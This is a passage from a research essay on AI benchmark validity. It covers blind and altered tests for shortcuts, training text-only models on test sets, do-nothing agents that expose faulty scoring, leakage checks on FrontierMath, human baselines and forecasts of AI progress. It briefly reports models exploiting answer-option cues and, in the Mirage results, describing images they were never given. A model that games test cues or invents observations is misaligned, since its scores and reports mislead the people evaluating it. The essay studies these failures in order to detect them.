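Correcting for chance also matters for the results in *Mirage*. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with the images and 43.9% without them. It kept 67% of its accuracy before the correction and 52% after chance is subtracted from both scores, which is still worrying for a test of medical images.

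Chance also affects the proposed fix. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. But if three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time. The method would therefore have removed about half of the medical questions even if their text contained no clues, compared with the 74% it did remove. The cleaned benchmarks changed some comparisons between models. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, GPT-5.1 went from leading Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8 points to trailing it by about 1 point.

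GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when researchers told it that a question's image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without mentioning it. Tests that announce the missing image may therefore underestimate how many questions a model can answer without it. When *Science Edge Evaluation* removed the images from its scientific questions, only 9.2% of 31,248 answers mentioned that necessary visual evidence was missing. Accuracy fell from 35.5% to 21.0%, although for ten of the 28 models the two versions of the questions also differed in other ways.

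*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that passes the test of removing the visual input. It has 522 questions, without answer options, about what people infer from a picture or video at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two others. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, against 93.1% for people. Without the pictures and videos, it scored only 6.6% and got just four questions right on all three attempts. Its ordinary score must therefore come largely from the visual input, though it could still be using misleading cues within the pictures.

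### Training a blind model on the test

A low blind score can also be falsely reassuring. It shows what a model can already answer without visual input, but a later model may learn patterns in the benchmark from similar training data. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose that designers look for these patterns before release. They split the test questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four parts with the answers, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once.

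On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, training raised the text-only model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. More than half of the counting questions had the answer "2". The same training barely helped on MMMU, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image. Models that answer MMMU questions without the image probably rely on general knowledge rather than patterns in the test. The method also revealed a difference between benchmarks that an ordinary blind test missed. A blind model scored near 25% on both MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions before training, but training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

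Brown and colleagues then removed the 54% of VSI-Bench questions with the most predictable answers. For a model trained on similar questions, the advantage of seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the advantage at 12.4 points, so the increase depended on which questions were removed. The advantage grew substantially for only two of the models tested, those that scored highest without the video.

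Designers need this more than they might think, because keeping a benchmark's test answers private doesn't protect it from shortcuts. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the private test set, it ranked above every leading image model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10%, though the radiologists hadn't trained on the benchmark's questions. This result shows that a model can do well on the test without using the X-rays, but not that the other models did so.

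### Can a model deserve credit for a blind answer?

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that success on partial input isn't always a flaw. They gave 12 language models the answer options from three knowledge benchmarks without the questions. All the models did better than guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Reasoning first improved accuracy significantly in only 15 of 36 cases when the models saw just the options, compared with 25 of 36 when they also saw the question.

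The researchers then read 180 of the models' reasoning traces on ARC. Some relied on superficial cues, such as picking the "messiest" number. Others recalled facts, rejected options that were false in themselves, or tried to infer the question. When models tried to infer the question, their version matched the real one 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% if they answered incorrectly. The models may have seen some of the questions in training, although none reproduced a question exactly.

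A model needs knowledge of science to work out a missing question from four options, so its ability to do this only slightly weakens the claim that it knows science. The same ability does undermine claims about vision, because if a model identifies a disease from the wording of the options, its score is no evidence that it can read the scan.

The argument's weak point is that it relies on what models write about their own reasoning. Balepur and colleagues checked that these reasoning traces agreed with the chosen answers and mentioned cues the researchers had planted. But in *Mirage*, models that were given no image often described one in detail, and these descriptions looked no different from descriptions of real images. A plausible trace can suggest how a model found an answer, but researchers need to change the question to confirm it.

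### Changing the cue

In an altered test, the intended skill still works but the suspected shortcut does not. Balepur and colleagues made one from a question that asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, a Gemini model correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the bottle.

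Altering a test gives the most direct evidence of a shortcut, as freezing the opponent did in Pong. Another such alteration is removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared formats for 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to do significantly better than when they had to write their own answers. When models had to finish reasoning before seeing the options, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well they answered without options.

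A drop in score on an altered test can also mean that the new version is harder or merely unfamiliar. HackAtari tested for added difficulty by having people play the changed games. The method's main limitation is that someone has to suspect a cue before they can alter it.

Varying a cue's strength measures how much a model depends on it. If the cue agrees with the right answer in a share p of cases, then

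accuracy = p × (accuracy when the cue agrees) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when it misleads).

A model might be right in 95% of cases where the cue agrees with the correct label and 60% of cases where it misleads. It would then score 91.5% if the cue agrees in 90% of cases (p = 0.9) and 77.5% if it agrees in 50% (p = 0.5). A model that ignores the cue would score about the same at both levels. But the cases where the cue misleads may be harder for other reasons, so retraining the model with the cue at several strengths gives more convincing evidence. Zech and colleagues did this with pneumonia rates at two hospitals, and the gap between the ordinary score and the outside score widened as the cue became stronger. Few other explanations fit that pattern, but the method requires control over the training data and a new model for every level.

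Attribution maps, such as the importance maps that researchers applied to Pong, sometimes suggest a cue nobody has thought of, like the metal marker on the X-rays, but in Pong they gave no hint that agents were following the wrong object. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained image models to depend on a planted cue and tested whether several kinds of explanation, including attribution maps, would reveal it. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't already know what to look for, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A map can therefore suggest cues to test, but a sensible-looking map is little evidence that the model isn't relying on a spurious one.

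### An agent that does nothing

Sometimes the error is in the scoring rule rather than in the model's use of a misleading cue. For agents, the natural check is to run a trivial agent that takes no action. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried this on τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from airline customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and a good agent should refuse them, but the scoring program also accepted an empty reply. An agent that always returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one based on GPT-4o had passed 35%.

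The floor of this test is therefore 38%. Suppose another agent scores 60% and passes all the tasks that the empty agent passed. It has solved only 22 of every 62 tasks that require it to do something, or 35%. Reporting those tasks separately would make the score much easier to interpret.

The do-nothing agent takes minutes to build and catches only the crudest faults. To find others, Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for agent benchmarks and applied it to ten popular ones. Seven had flaws in how they judged success, and seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill or fail despite having it. On KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors, incomplete tests overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. The researchers also used the checklist to revise a cybersecurity benchmark, which reduced the overstatement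 of agents' scores by 33 percentage points. This reduction was measured on only one benchmark, by the people who designed the checklist.

Automated audits can search for such faults on a larger scale. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 219 flaws in ten agent benchmarks. Scoring programs can also reject correct work, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Testing with an agent that does nothing can't reveal this error, so evaluators also need to run a known correct solution through the scoring program.

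### Methods and the errors they catch

| Method | Weak baseline | Selective reporting | Shortcut | Faulty scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic simple baseline | Yes, for prediction tasks | No | No | No |
| Curve of score against tuning budget | Yes, if tuning was unequal | Partly, if it includes every trial | No | No |
| List of best published scores | Yes, if a better score exists | No | No | No |
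| Preregistration | Only if someone reviews the plan | Yes, if written before any runs | No | No |
| Registered report | Partly, through early review | Yes | Only if a reviewer suspects it | No |
| Challenge with hidden answers | Partly, if strong rivals enter | Partly, but not choice among private versions | No | No |
| Checklist | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, if it covers scoring |
| Release of every output | No | Yes, if it includes every run | No | Yes |
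| Partial-input test | No | No | Yes, if the cue is in the remaining input | No |
| Blind model trained on the test | No | No | Yes, including patterns that later models could learn | No |
| Altered test | No | No | Yes, for a suspected cue | No |
| Varying a cue's strength | No | No | Yes, and it measures dependence | No |
| Attribution map | No | No | Suggests cues to test | No |
| Do-nothing agent | No | No | No | Yes, if inaction earns points |

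## Do these errors mean that progress in AI has been overstated?

Researchers have overstated the gains from many individual methods, but it doesn't follow that the best AI systems are less capable than they seem. A weak baseline exaggerates how much one method improves on another, but it doesn't distort measurements of how capable the strongest systems are. In the invented X-ray comparison, a fair evaluation cut the new method's gain from 5 points to 1 but lowered its score only from 85% to 83%.

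Weak baselines exaggerate a field's progress because they understate how well earlier methods perform. If ten papers in a row each report a gain of 5 points when the true gain is 1, the claims add up to 50 points of progress, but a fair retest of the first baseline and the last method would show a gain of 10.

Selective reporting can also raise the top score, though often by only a few points. Shortcuts and faulty tests matter more for judging AI as a whole, because they affect how well a score measures ability. A faulty test can make a system look better or worse than it is.

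### Forecasts against results

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most groups had predicted too little progress. If inflated evaluations had misled people about AI in general, their forecasts should have been too high. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

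| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
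| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most people's. Those rows are weaker evidence than they look, because scores could rise faster than ability if a test is leaked or badly designed. Revenue and use don't have that problem, but they are poor measures of any particular skill.

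Open problems in mathematics provide better evidence. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution, found with AI, to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of such a success by the end of 2027.

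Weak baselines, leakage and shortcuts can't explain these results. A proof doesn't need to beat a baseline, there was no published solution that could have leaked, and an argument that skips a necessary step isn't a proof. Selective reporting is still possible, since companies have more reason to announce the problems their systems solved than the ones they failed on. The solved problems therefore show what AI can do but not how often it succeeds.

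Some forecasts of AI progress were too low, but others were accurate or too high. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters expected 62% and the best result was 82%. Progress was slower than in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. AI has so far had little effect on employment and economic output, as most forecasters expected.

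Todd says the forecasts were low because progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's own forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one, which continued.

### FrontierMath's hardest problems

The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, which has four tiers of problems. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

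Part of the rise could come from a change in the test. Epoch AI revised the problems in June 2026. According to systems-analysis.ru, the new Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of which are public and don't count toward the main score, so 97.6% means 40 right answers out of 41. The earlier scores were out of 48. Even if the revision had removed seven problems that GPT-5.4 Pro couldn't solve, its score would have risen only from 38% to 44%.

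Leakage is a more serious concern, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI kept the other 20 private, which allows a direct check, since a model that had learned the answers should do better on the problems OpenAI could see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the hidden ones. On the three easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of the hidden ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

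Leakage could explain even less of GPT-6 Astra's score. If the revision only removed problems and OpenAI gained no further access, at least 13 of the 41 problems were still hidden from the company, and the model missed at most one of them.

Choosing the better of two runs can't explain much either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six problems, though not all the same ones. Counting a problem as solved if either run solved it gives eight, or 17%. The two extra problems would matter when comparing two similar models, but they are a small gain compared with a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

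These scores don't show which changes made the models better. GPT-6 Astra's score could be correct even if a paper exaggerated the effect of any one of those changes.

### When a test scores a model too low

Faulty problems in a benchmark can make AI progress look slower than it is. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 software bugs, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI audited it. The audit implied that about 82 of the 500 problems had faulty tests or descriptions. A model that failed all of those and solved everything else would score 83.6%, so the best models' scores had almost no room left to rise.

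Leaked solutions could push scores in the other direction, since a model that has memorized the original fix can pass even an unfair test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". It also notes that in February 2026 Epoch AI significantly upgraded the software it uses to run the models, so differences between scores from before and after that date may be partly due to the upgrade.

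Passing the tests can also make a solution look more useful than it is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid software maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review AI solutions alongside the original human ones. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected many solutions that passed the automatic tests. The reviews covered 95 of the 500 problems, and the newest models were from 2025. The replacement benchmark SWE-bench Pro also has flaws. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that OpenAI found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, including tests that were too strict.

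Poor tools can lower a model's score as much as poor tests can, just as bad prompts and answer formats lowered the starting scores in papers on RL for reasoning. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive reasoning tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects every company's models to the tasks (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). OpenAI reported 99.9% with custom software.

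The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing models because the other models used the same software. The higher score is better evidence of what the model can do with suitable tools, but some of the credit may belong to the people who built those tools. To find out how much, somebody would have to run competing models with equally well-designed software.

### Right once or right every time

A system can be highly capable and still fail too often to be trusted to work unsupervised. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a group.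 Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Any score below 100% falls when the test requires several successes in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four questions in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. The lower figure may therefore reflect only the same occasional errors as the ordinary score, but it is more useful to someone who wants to leave the model unsupervised.

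Kelly and colleagues also chose starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The scores are therefore a poor estimate of how often models fail on easy questions in general. They are better evidence of where models fail, though the choice of questions affects that too. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

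The best models are more consistent on some practical tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that require a long series of requests to other software, each depending on earlier ones. The models completed between 85% and 92% of tasks at least once, and between 42% and 86% all five times. For the strongest models, the share completed all five times was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below their average score, compared with 26.3 points for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model.

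Testing a model by repeating the identical question can still overstate its reliability. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), 13 models often changed their answers when researchers reworded a question without changing its meaning, even with random variation in the output switched off.

How much a system's failures matter depends on how it is used. A mathematician can discard 99 failed proofs and keep the one that passes a proof checker. A hospital has no such checker for diagnoses, so a system that is right in one of five attempts may be of little use.

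### People as the baseline

Claims that AI outperforms people also need a fair baseline. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, organises existing language models into a panel that asks questions, orders tests and settles on a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a test of the system on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The panel raised the accuracy of ordinary models by 11 points on average, so testing those models alone would have understated what they could do. Physicians with a median of 12 years' experience got 20% right.

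The physicians couldn't use textbooks or consult colleagues. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected to these unusual restrictions and argued that 21 generalists were too few for broad conclusions. In October 2026 Microsoft's researchers published a study in Science that included physicians who could use textbooks and search the internet. 박 (2026) reports the results with and without these aids in a Korean news article, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

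| Comparison | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 preprint, no references | 85.5% | 20% | 65.5 |
| 2026 study, no references | 83% | 22% | 61 |
| 2026 study, with references | 83% | 36% | 47 |
| 2026 study, emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 |

In the 2026 study, withholding references accounts for 14 points of the 61-point gap, or a little under a quarter. The 2025 comparison exaggerated the system's advantage, but the system still beat a stronger baseline. In fluid simulation, by contrast, stronger baselines reversed seven of the ten results that McGreivy and Hakim re-examined.

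The baseline could be stronger. The report cites TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams, not generalists, would handle such cases in a real hospital. The cases were also simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish whether patients would do better with the system. Microsoft has arranged a study of real patients at a Boston hospital.

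Other human baselines are small or old. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, takes its human score of 83.7% from nine people. Its website used to say that people beat every model, including a version of Claude Fable that scored 81.9%, but that claim is now crossed out. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of nine people has a standard error of 3.3 points, so the 1.8-point lead could easily have been due to chance.

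ForecastBench compares predictions by AI systems and people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, argues in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems are now about as good as superforecasters. Good Judgment replies in *Not So Fast* that the human predictions date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how those people would do on newer questions. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because superforecasting is its business, but a new contest in which people and AI systems answer the same questions would be better evidence than an estimate.

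A model can also outscore people on a test without helping them do the work. To measure help, researchers need a control group that does the same work without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports such a trial, with 153 novices working in a laboratory. Access to AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. A good score on written biology questions could not have shown whether the models would help, because laboratory work also takes practical skill.

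The result doesn't rule out a useful effect. If the novices were split evenly and half of the control group completed a given task, AI would have had to change the success rate by about 16 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The models also dated from mid-2025, when the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier was about 5%.
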